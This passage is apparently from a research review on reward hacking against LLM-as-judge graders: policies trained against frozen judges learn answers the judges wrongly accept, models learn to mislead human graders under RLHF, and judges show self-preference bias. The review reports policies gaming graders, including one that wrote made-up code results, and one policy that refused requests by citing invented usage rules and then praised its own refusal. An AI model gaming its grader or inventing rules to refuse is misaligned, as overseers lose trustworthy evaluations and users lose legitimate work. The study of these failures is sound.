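The policies also went further than their judges. Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. But it refused only 5% of present-day capitals, even though the OLMo judge would have rejected 46% of its correct answers about them. Llama seems to have turned a difference of degree into something close to a rule. Qwen did this less consistently. It usually refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge would have rejected, but it still refused 31–58% of the ones its strict judges would have accepted. So the size of a policy's bias is a poor guide to the size of the grader's.

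This blind spot did not benefit the policy. Llama's score on new questions (counting 100 for a correct answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one) fell from 80.7 before training to 69.0 after training with the strict Qwen judge. Training with the answer key instead raised it to 83.7. Llama still knew most of the capitals it had refused to give, since it got 94% of them right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

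The harm is also easy to miss in a count of grading errors. Once the policy stops naming former capitals, the judge has no correct answers about them left to reject, so its wrong rejections stop while its false acceptances continue. Someone auditing the grades might conclude that the judge had become more lenient toward the policy, when its rejections had trained the policy to withhold correct answers. The overall refusal rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because policies trained with strict judges withheld about as many answers they knew as policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges changed only which answers the policies withheld.

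### What a test on new questions can tell

If a grader's errors favor a trained policy, a sensible first step is to grade the policy's answers to questions it never trained on and compare the false acceptance rate with the policy's rate before training. The earlier rate matters because some judges, like Zhou's, are lenient from the start.

If the extra leniency disappears on new questions, the policy has probably memorized accidental grader errors. This result also counts against partiality, because the author is the same on both sets of questions. If the extra leniency remains, the grader's errors probably have a pattern that the policy has learned to use. Partiality would also persist on new questions, so this result doesn't distinguish it from a blind spot. The fixed list of verdicts and the program that accepted near misses both produced errors that carried over to new questions, and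 neither had any information about the author.

The test works only if nobody has used the same grader to choose among the new answers. With best-of-n selection, the hash grader would look lenient on new questions too, because it would also have picked the answers to those.

A clean result on new questions also doesn't rule out blind spots in the grader, since the policy may not have found them. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never used the word during training, so the fault had no effect. When they trained a different Qwen model against the same grader, it learned to write code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a faultless grader.

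### How far the evidence reaches

The hash result is hard to dispute because it follows from how the grader works and also appeared in smaller models. Yue and Vance's broader claim, that a judge's false acceptances mostly stay on the training questions, rests on one preprint that studied short answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Most of the runs also used a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. Without the penalty, far more of the answers to new questions changed, and Llama's accuracy fell by about half in two runs with a lenient judge.

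They also tried to extend the work on blind spots to open-ended requests. The judges' wrong rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers had no blind spot to study and trained no policy. It is still unknown whether a doubt about one kind of request would spread in the same way in longer writing.

Errors probably spread more easily when answers are longer, because a policy can change more about how they are written. The answers in these runs were at most 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Wang trained policies to write full solutions to math problems, each up to 256 tokens long. In one pairing of a small policy with a larger judge, the share of solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

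## What training does to the errors of a frozen language-model judge

Wang's judge accepted more solutions even as fewer of them were correct. Other researchers had already measured this divergence between grade and quality, first with reward models and then with human graders.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of collecting human opinions by letting one large reward model stand in for them. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as the truth in this experiment, rose at first and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. For best-of-n, the curve follows

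true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before the true score began to fall. With best-of-n, d grows slowly, from about 1.4 with 16 candidates to 3.2 with 60,000, so a small trial may never reach the peak.

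The fall rules out independent bell-curve errors as the whole explanation, because with only those errors the winner's quality would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimized outputs stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

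Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. As a substitute for human approval during training, they used reward models to score the answers and the two easiest unit tests to score the programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The graders had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and weren't told which version of the model had written it.

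| Task and reward | False acceptance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so training can't have raised them by fixing the easily caught mistakes and leaving the rest. The graders spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

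People can still get tired or change their standards. Later experiments avoided this with frozen language-model judges.

### One model, two rewards

In Zhou's math experiment, the policy wrote four answers to each training question and the judge scored them. Training then paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and made the policy favor the accepted one. The policy wrote both answers in each pair, so a fixed bonus for the policy's answers would have made no difference either.

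On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average over three runs, while accuracy by the hidden answer key went from 21% to 20%. The difference between pass rate and accuracy obeys an identity:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × wrong rejection rate

The first term is the number of false acceptances per answer graded, and the second is the number of false rejections. The gap is the first minus the second, so it is zero when a grader makes both errors equally often. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 65.1 − 0.209 × 3.6, or about 51 percentage points. After training, the average gap was 73.5 points.

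The identity also shows that the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the same policy reason, it started at 84% accuracy, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and training produced a gap of only 9. But the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, so a small gap can be the result of a good policy rather than a good judge.

The untrained judge's false acceptance rate still rose from 65% to 89%, even though the judge was held fixed. In the same test with two larger Qwen models, the rate rose from 44% to 93% and from 60% to 89%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so training had mostly replaced wrong answers with others that the judge was more likely to accept. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, and they looked orderly but had faulty arithmetic.

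Training on the judge's choices raised the judge's pass rate by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. A control experiment used the same data and training method but chose the preferred answers with the answer key instead of the judge. In the control, accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The same model wrote the answers in both experiments, so it is hard to attribute the 14-point rise to who wrote them. The experiments differed in whether the judge's errors had helped select the preferred answers.

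### Choosing programs with a strict or lenient judge

In Zhou's best-of-16 test on code, which involved no training, the gap grew from 20 points to 59 with the policy's own model as judge. Zhou then had other judges select from the same 1,920 programs, and the gap for the selected programs was 38 points with a larger Qwen judge and 52 with a Gemma judge.

For a Llama judge, the gap was −11 points with a strict prompt and +72 with a more lenient one. In a related test on single programs, this judge rejected about 90% of working programs under the strict prompt and accepted 92% of faulty ones under the lenient prompt. With the strict prompt, the judge made almost no false acceptances, so selection had few to magnify.

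The swing is also a reason to be careful about inferring motives from the direction of the errors. With the policy, the programs and the judge's weights unchanged, a different prompt made a grader that had seemed biased against the policy seem biased in its favor.

### Five runs that began alike

Zhou repeated the math experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The five runs differed only in their random seeds. For three of them, a Qwen judge not used in training also graded the answers.

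| Run | Answers the Gemma judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Wrong answers the Qwen judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | not tested |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | not tested |

Acceptance rose in three of the five runs. The judge and the policy were equally related in all five, so favoritism toward a related model should have had much the same effect each time. The Qwen judge's acceptance rose in the same runs as the Gemma judge's and not in the other one. Something in the answers must have differed between the runs and affected both judges, even though they come from different companies.

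The answers also grew longer in the three inflated runs, but the accepted wrong answers in the Qwen experiment did not, so length alone can't explain both results.

### Judges that took no part in training

Llama and Gemma judges also came to accept more of the Qwen policy's wrong answers, although they had no connection to the policy and their verdicts never affected its training. If the original judge had accepted more wrong answers only because it favored the policy, the acceptance rates of these outside judges should have stayed roughly flat. Their rise is what we should expect if training had found wrong answers with features that many judges overrate.

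The starting rates differ, so the raw increases are hard to compare. It is fairer to compare the fraction of its original rejection rate that each judge lost. A judge that went from rejecting 40% of wrong answers to rejecting 10% would have lost three quarters of its rejection rate. The figures below come from the most conservative of three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Share of rejection rate lost |
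|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% → 91% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 17% |

The policy's own model lost the most as a judge, which could partly reflect favoritism. But the policy had also trained against that judge, and a policy will naturally find weaknesses specific to the judge it trains against. The Gemma judge lost more than both of the larger Qwen judges, which suggests that favoritism toward the Qwen family did not matter much.

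The judges from the three families also came to make some of the same mistakes. After training, 255 wrong answers were newly accepted by all three. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted anything at the earlier stage, so these can't simply be answers that one judge had always accepted and the others later accepted too.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports a more extreme form of transfer in open-ended writing. One policy learned to refuse requests by citing invented usage rules and then to praise its own refusal. Its outputs also scored well with GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training.

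Judges can agree and still be partial. All of these judges are language models trained on overlapping kinds of text, and they may all give higher scores to writing that resembles their own. That would be a blind spot, unless they do so only because they classify the writing as machine-written. In that case they are partial, and these experiments wouldn't detect it.

### Twelve policy–judge pairs

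Wang varied the judge much more widely. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, already trained a little on worked solutions. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and stayed frozen. Each judge was given a math problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" relative to "No".

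To count acceptances, Wang set each pair's cutoff so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table also gives the judge's initial AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

| Judge | Policy size | Initial AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
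|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% |
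| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% |

False acceptance rose in all twelve pairs. Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to lose less of their rejection rate (rank correlation −0.69), although with only twelve pairs the uncertainty runs from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, larger judges degraded less, much as Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models.

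Sharing a model family with the policy seems to have mattered little. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all paired with the smaller Qwen policy, the Qwen judge lost 37% of its rejection rate, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. The Qwen judge was therefore the hardest to exploit, whereas a strong bias toward its own family should have made it the easiest. The judges also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that family has no effect.

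Transfer between judges was weaker than in Zhou's experiment. Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those found against the weakest Qwen judge barely raised Llama's false acceptance rate, or even lowered it. Those found against the two stronger Qwen judges reduced Llama's rejection rate by 7% to 36%. Transfer is evidence against favoritism, but poor transfer isn't evidence for it, since the wrong answers that policies learned from Yue and Vance's hash grader hardly transferred to a different hash either.

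### What the policies learned

None of the twelve pairs gained more than 4 points in average accuracy on held-out problems. Accuracy stayed flat under the Qwen2.5-7B judge and often fell under weaker judges. In the worst case, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while its judge accepted nearly everything.

Flat accuracy might only mean that the policies couldn't learn much in so short a time. Wang tested this by repeating the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges. Unlike Zhou's control, this one shows what the policies could have learned, but Wang doesn't report whether the judges' acceptance would have risen anyway.

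A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. In the four rising pairs that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently. That answer was not correct any more often than before.

### How 5 + 8 + 28 became 31

Wang gives an example of a wrong answer that the judge accepted, on a problem about three children and their pictures. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out the second and third children's pictures (5 + 3 = 8 and 8 + 20 = 28) and explained that the total is the sum of the three numbers. Only the last step, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, was wrong.

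The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave this answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the score needed for acceptance. The judge had to reply with a single word, which left no space to redo the addition. Almost everything in the answer was a sign of a good solution, including the plan, two correct calculations and a final answer in the expected format. The answer contains no mention of its author, message to the judge or request for leniency.

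This kind of slip was not the most common. Wang classified 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error, which was an incorrect setup of the problem in 127, a faulty calculation in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. A few of the 220 were actually correct, but Wang's program had misread them.

Another of Wang's problems shows that the weakness was there before training. It asks for the population of a city, which is 12,000. Two of the untrained 0.5B policy's wrong answers were 7,000 and 14,500. The Qwen2.5-3B judge scored them 0.15 and 0.32, so with a cutoff of 0.24 it rejected the first and accepted the second. After 22 training steps, the policy calculated that 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 550 and answered 1,550. The same judge scored that answer 0.68, although it was further from the correct answer than either of the earlier two.

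### What a frozen judge rules out

A frozen judge's false acceptance rate can change only if the answers change, so the judge can't have developed a bias toward the policy during training.

This doesn't quite rule out partiality. A judge might always have favored text it recognized as its own, and training might have made the policy's text easier to recognize. The rise would then come from the answers but still depend on who the judge thought had written them. The outside judges and the two Gemma runs without inflation make this unlikely as the main cause. It also fits poorly with Zhou's finding that the Qwen judge rejected nearly all of the same wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer first. But none of these experiments gave a judge the same text under different authors' names, so they don't measure partiality directly.

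### Were the judges balanced to begin with?

The judge being frozen explains only the rise, not why Zhou's judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Training made that judge look more one-sided, but it was far from balanced to begin with. Before training, its error rates on the 1,319 test problems correspond to about 680 false acceptances and 10 wrong rejections.

Zhou's figures allow a rough check for favoritism before training, because a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge both graded wrong answers from untrained Qwen and Gemma policies.

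| Judge | Qwen's wrong answers accepted | Gemma's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 34.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 54% |

The Gemma judge was more lenient toward both policies, and both judges accepted Qwen's mistakes more readily. Averaging over the table cancels these differences. The judges accepted about 60% of wrong answers from their own family and 55% from the other, a difference of 4 points before rounding. This could be slight favoritism, a blind spot shared by models in the same family, or chance, since the answers came from different numbers of problems. The difference is small compared with the 65% that needs explaining, so most of the initial leniency was probably a general tendency to accept wrong answers.

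Some of Wang's pairs started closer to balance. The figures below are the gaps between acceptance and accuracy for the 1.5B policy on held-out problems.

| Judge | Gap before training | Gap after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 points | 49 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 points | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 points | 31 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 points | 56 points |

The Llama judge's false acceptances and wrong rejections were nearly equal in number at the start, but after training the false acceptances outnumbered the wrong rejections by 49 per 100 answers. The selection argument predicts this shift. However, part of the initial balance came from Wang's choice of cutoff, which made every judge reject a fifth of the correct answers in the sample used to set it. The balance also didn't mean that the Llama judge was accurate. It was already accepting 54% of wrong answers, so there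 were many existing errors for the policy to exploit during training.

Both studies mostly concern grade-school math, with policies of at most 14 billion parameters in Zhou's study and 1.5 billion in Wang's. Zhou restricted the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and Wang gave the judges no chance to reason. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a strong judge that works through each problem. Each study has a single author, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript for Wang's, while Wang directed the work and checked the numbers. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, which is reassuring, but the exact percentages need replication.

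## Why one-sided errors do not show a motive: the case of self-preference

A developer who finds that a grader's errors nearly all favor a trained policy has learned very little about whether the grader is partial. Bayes' rule shows how little:

odds of partiality afterwards = odds before × (chance of such errors if the grader is partial ÷ chance of such errors if it is impartial)

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that the grader is partial to the policy, which is odds of 1 to 9. After long training against this grader, most of its errors favor the policy. A partial grader would produce that result, say, 99% of the time, but selection would make an impartial grader produce it too, say 95% of the time. The result therefore multiplies the odds of partiality by 99/95, or about 1.04, which raises the probability from 10% to 10.4%.

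The same errors would be stronger evidence of partiality if they came from ordinary outputs that nobody had selected or trained. Some impartial graders are lenient, so perhaps 20% of impartial graders would show the pattern, compared with 90% of partial ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, and the probability of partiality rises to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on what an impartial grader would do in the same conditions.

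Even a large number of one-sided errors doesn't show that a grader is partial. In Su's experiment, 40 of GPT-4o's 43 errors about the trained model favored it. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 660 million tries. The errors on these answers were therefore not balanced, but the grader could still be impartial, because selection makes an impartial grader's errors one-sided too.

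Reading the judge's explanations doesn't help much either. Zhou's judge had to explain every score, even for wrong answers. A judge fooled by an answer will give reasons for accepting it, such as clear steps or a sensible plan, and a partial judge may well give the same reasons. An explanation helps distinguish the two only if it contains something a fooled judge would be unlikely to write, such as a remark about who wrote the answer.

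### Judges that vote for their own answers

Research on self-preference, the claim that language-model judges favor their own outputs, has run into the same problem. In a typical experiment, two models answer a question, and one of them then judges which answer is better without seeing the models' names. The judge's votes for itself don't show partiality unless researchers compare them with how an impartial judge would have voted on the same answers. The main complications are that some models write better answers than others and that some questions are harder to judge. Selection matters less here because nobody has optimized the answers against the judge.

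The crudest measure of self-preference is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this measure can mislead. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. When Llama judged the same answers, the votes split evenly. By this measure, Qwen looks slightly biased and Llama looks fair.

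Chen and colleagues also had three models from other families vote on the answers, and treated the majority verdict as a gold judgment. This panel gave Qwen 54.5% of the wins. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. The panel is only a substitute for the truth, and it agreed with people on 74% of the 100 comparisons they also judged.

Chen and colleagues measure self-preference as the judge's win rate for itself minus the gold win rate, which is how often its answers deserve to win. This removes the effect of answer quality, but a judge that votes at random can still look biased. It gives itself 50% of the wins, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it scores 42 points without any preference for its own answers. The smallest judge they tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points, and the 14B version scored 2.1. They concluded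 that larger models are less biased toward themselves.

### Another model's wrong answer

To separate confusion from favoritism, we need to know how often a judge votes for wrong answers that it did not write. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) measured this directly.

They start with a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. The judge compares the two answers, and they record the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge votes again. The question, the reference answer and the correct verdict all stay the same, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favor. The measure is

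excess = average of [s(own wrong answer, reference) − s(other model's wrong answer, reference)]

where s(A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for A over B. If several other models got the question wrong, the second term averages over them. The judge also sees each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first cancels out. For open-ended tasks, a "wrong" answer is one that neutral models rated below the reference.

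Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They tested 16 models on nine datasets, with 37,448 comparisons. The table below shows the AlpacaEval results. The Qwen judges all compared answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, and the last two rows average over several reference models.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for other models' worse answers | Excess (points) |
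|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen judge chose almost at random, whoever had written the answer, so its 41.7 points of apparent self-preference were probably almost all random error. Larger Qwen judges voted for worse answers less often, but they improved more on other models' answers than on their own. Their excess of votes for their own worse answers therefore grew with size, whereas self-preference had appeared to shrink under the earlier measure. So the control can change which judges look biased, as well as how biased they look.

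Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own worse answers 39.1% of the time and for other models' worse answers 32.3% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues present this result as a fall from 39.1% to 6.8%, but the second number is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. If we take 32.3% as the rate for an impartial judge of the same ability, a single vote by Llama for its own worse answer has a likelihood ratio of 39.1 ÷ 32.3, or 1.21. That would raise a 10% prior probability of self-preference to about 12%. The difference is too large to be chance over the 2,038 answers in the test, but one such vote is only weak evidence of self-preference.

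Some judges also wrote out their reasoning before voting. After doing so on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 68.2% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 58.5% of the time. This judge usually argued for other models' wrong answers too, so a written argument for a wrong answer is weak evidence of self-preference.

### What the 89.6% measures

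The best-known number from Roytburg and colleagues, 89.6%, is the average reduction in measured self-preference under the control, though the wording of their abstract could suggest that it is the share that survives. For each judge and dataset, they calculate how far the original rate falls when the excess replaces it. The reduction is 83% for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval and 47% for Gemma-2-9B. Averaging the reductions across their main results table gives 89.6% if we leave out the two datasets of news summaries.

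Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own. Llama-3.2-3B's reduction on MMLU, for example, was 167%. Such cases offset judges that kept a large preference, so the average doesn't show that a typical judge keeps a tenth of its bias. The starting rates also include ordinary confusion, so a judge that guesses at random starts with 50% "self-preference" and shows a reduction of 100%.

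Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the table, 28 still had a statistically significant excess. At the other extreme, GPT-4 chose its own worse news summaries 47% of the time but other models' worse ones 70% of the time.

### The preference that remains

The remaining preference appears mostly in stronger judges. On MMLU, the excess was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists and say they aim to show where to look for it.

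Part of this excess may still reflect quality. Some wrong answers are better than others, and a strong model's mistakes are probably more plausible than those of the weaker models that replace it. As a check, Roytburg and colleagues used only wrong answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over math, coding and MMLU, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9. For Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 12.8 to 7.9. They regard these results as consistent with their main ones, which is fair for the direction of the effect, but the drop for the 32B judge is large.

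A judge may also favor its own wrong answer because it believes that answer is correct. If it believes the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, it will tend to vote for B, and its own answer is always B, while another model's wrong answer might be C. Restricting the replacements to those with the same wrong final answer removes this difference. The excess was still 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, so belief in the final answer doesn't explain it. These judges preferred something about how their own answers reached the wrong conclusion.

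### Criteria that a program can check

Studies from 2026 using other methods also find self-preference in judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges one yes-or-no criterion at a time, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a program passes a certain test. A computer could check every verdict. For each judge, they divided its false acceptance rate on its own outputs by its false acceptance rate on outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

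On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because its verdicts were 97% correct overall, which means the rate in the denominator must be small. Still, its confidence interval runs from 17 to 25, far above 1.

GPT-5 also writes better programs than most of the others, so its remaining bugs might be harder for any judge to find. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by difficulty, measured by how accurately the 12 judges had graded them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14, 15 and 7 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B dropped to 1.1 in the hardest group but was higher in the easier ones.

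This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's result. It doesn't rule out difficulty specific to one judge, since a model that misread a problem when writing the program may misread it again when grading. Pombal and colleagues' other results are weaker. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of five judges, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.7, meaning it graded its own responses more strictly than other models'.

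### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

Answer quality also cancels out when different judges grade the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families cast 9,312 votes on answers from all four families. No judge voted on its own answers, so the study tested whether judges favor other models from their own family.

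Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes self-preference with answer quality. The difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. The Qwen judge favored its family by 16 points, but Qwen's answers were the strongest, so an impartial judge would have preferred them too. The Yi judge showed no preference by this measure because Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid the preference it had.

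Awuni and colleagues replaced this with

lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other families' judges

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a lift of 7.6 points. All four families had a positive lift, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The similar rough calculation for Zhou's Qwen and Gemma judges gave about 4 points. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the estimated preference, although the two human graders agreed with each other only 66.5% of the time.

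Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same principle to individual answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

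### A taste for familiar text

These two studies give fairly strong evidence that judges prefer their own side's answers for reasons other than the quality that all judges recognize. But the judges may prefer a style rather than an author, which would make the preference a blind spot. For example, a model that has learned to cite guidelines in medical answers will probably also rank such answers highly. If the other judges care less about citations, the model will seem to favor itself.

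Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Awuni and colleagues found that text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They warn against reading this as the share of the effect that predictability causes, since something else could make related text both more predictable and more attractive to the judge.

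Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one shared style. In one pairing, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score from 18.7 points to 7.2 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting may also have narrowed the real difference in quality, which alone would lower the weaker model's score.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own writing from the test. Ten models each chose 20 sentences for a story from a list of 200 ready-made ones, which described things such as characters and events, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge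 also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. The average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighboring scores. Although this drop depends on excluding two judges, a further analysis of all ten, which let self-preference vary between judges, also found no significant average effect. The judges did vary considerably around that average.

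A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a judge might have recognized its own selections. Yet on average, judges did not favor their own selections in their scores. This is one unusual task, but the result is easier to explain if self-preference usually comes from the writing.

The direction of the preference also varies. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral. The differences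 ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The subtraction probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. Their baseline designates each answer in a pair equally often, so on average it equals half the share of pairs in which the model chooses the same answer when the order is switched. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistent judges, but a model that tends to choose long answers and also writes them will still seem to favor itself.

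Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are particularly hard to explain by a general bias toward its own work. It preferred other models' answers in this test, graded its own programs too leniently in Pombal and colleagues' coding test, and showed no clear preference in their other two tests. The methods differ, but a judge that favored its own work because it was its own would probably have done so more consistently.

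Further statistical adjustment cannot fully settle whether the remaining preference is partiality, because each text in these comparisons has only one author. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) applies a familiar result from measurement theory. If every item can have its own unknown quality, no amount of data will separate that quality from the effect of a feature that never changes for that item. The standard remedy is to vary the feature while keeping the item the same. For authorship, this means showing a judge the same text under different authors' names.

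## Evidence that some graders do respond to author or consequences

When a judge grades the same text twice and only the stated author or the consequence of the verdict differs, selection can't explain a difference between the grades. The text has the same mistakes and style both times, so a blind spot should affect both grades equally, even if the text came from a policy trained against that judge.

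Both grades have to be new, because luck inflates any grade that researchers used to pick the texts. The main experiments below collected new grades under each condition.

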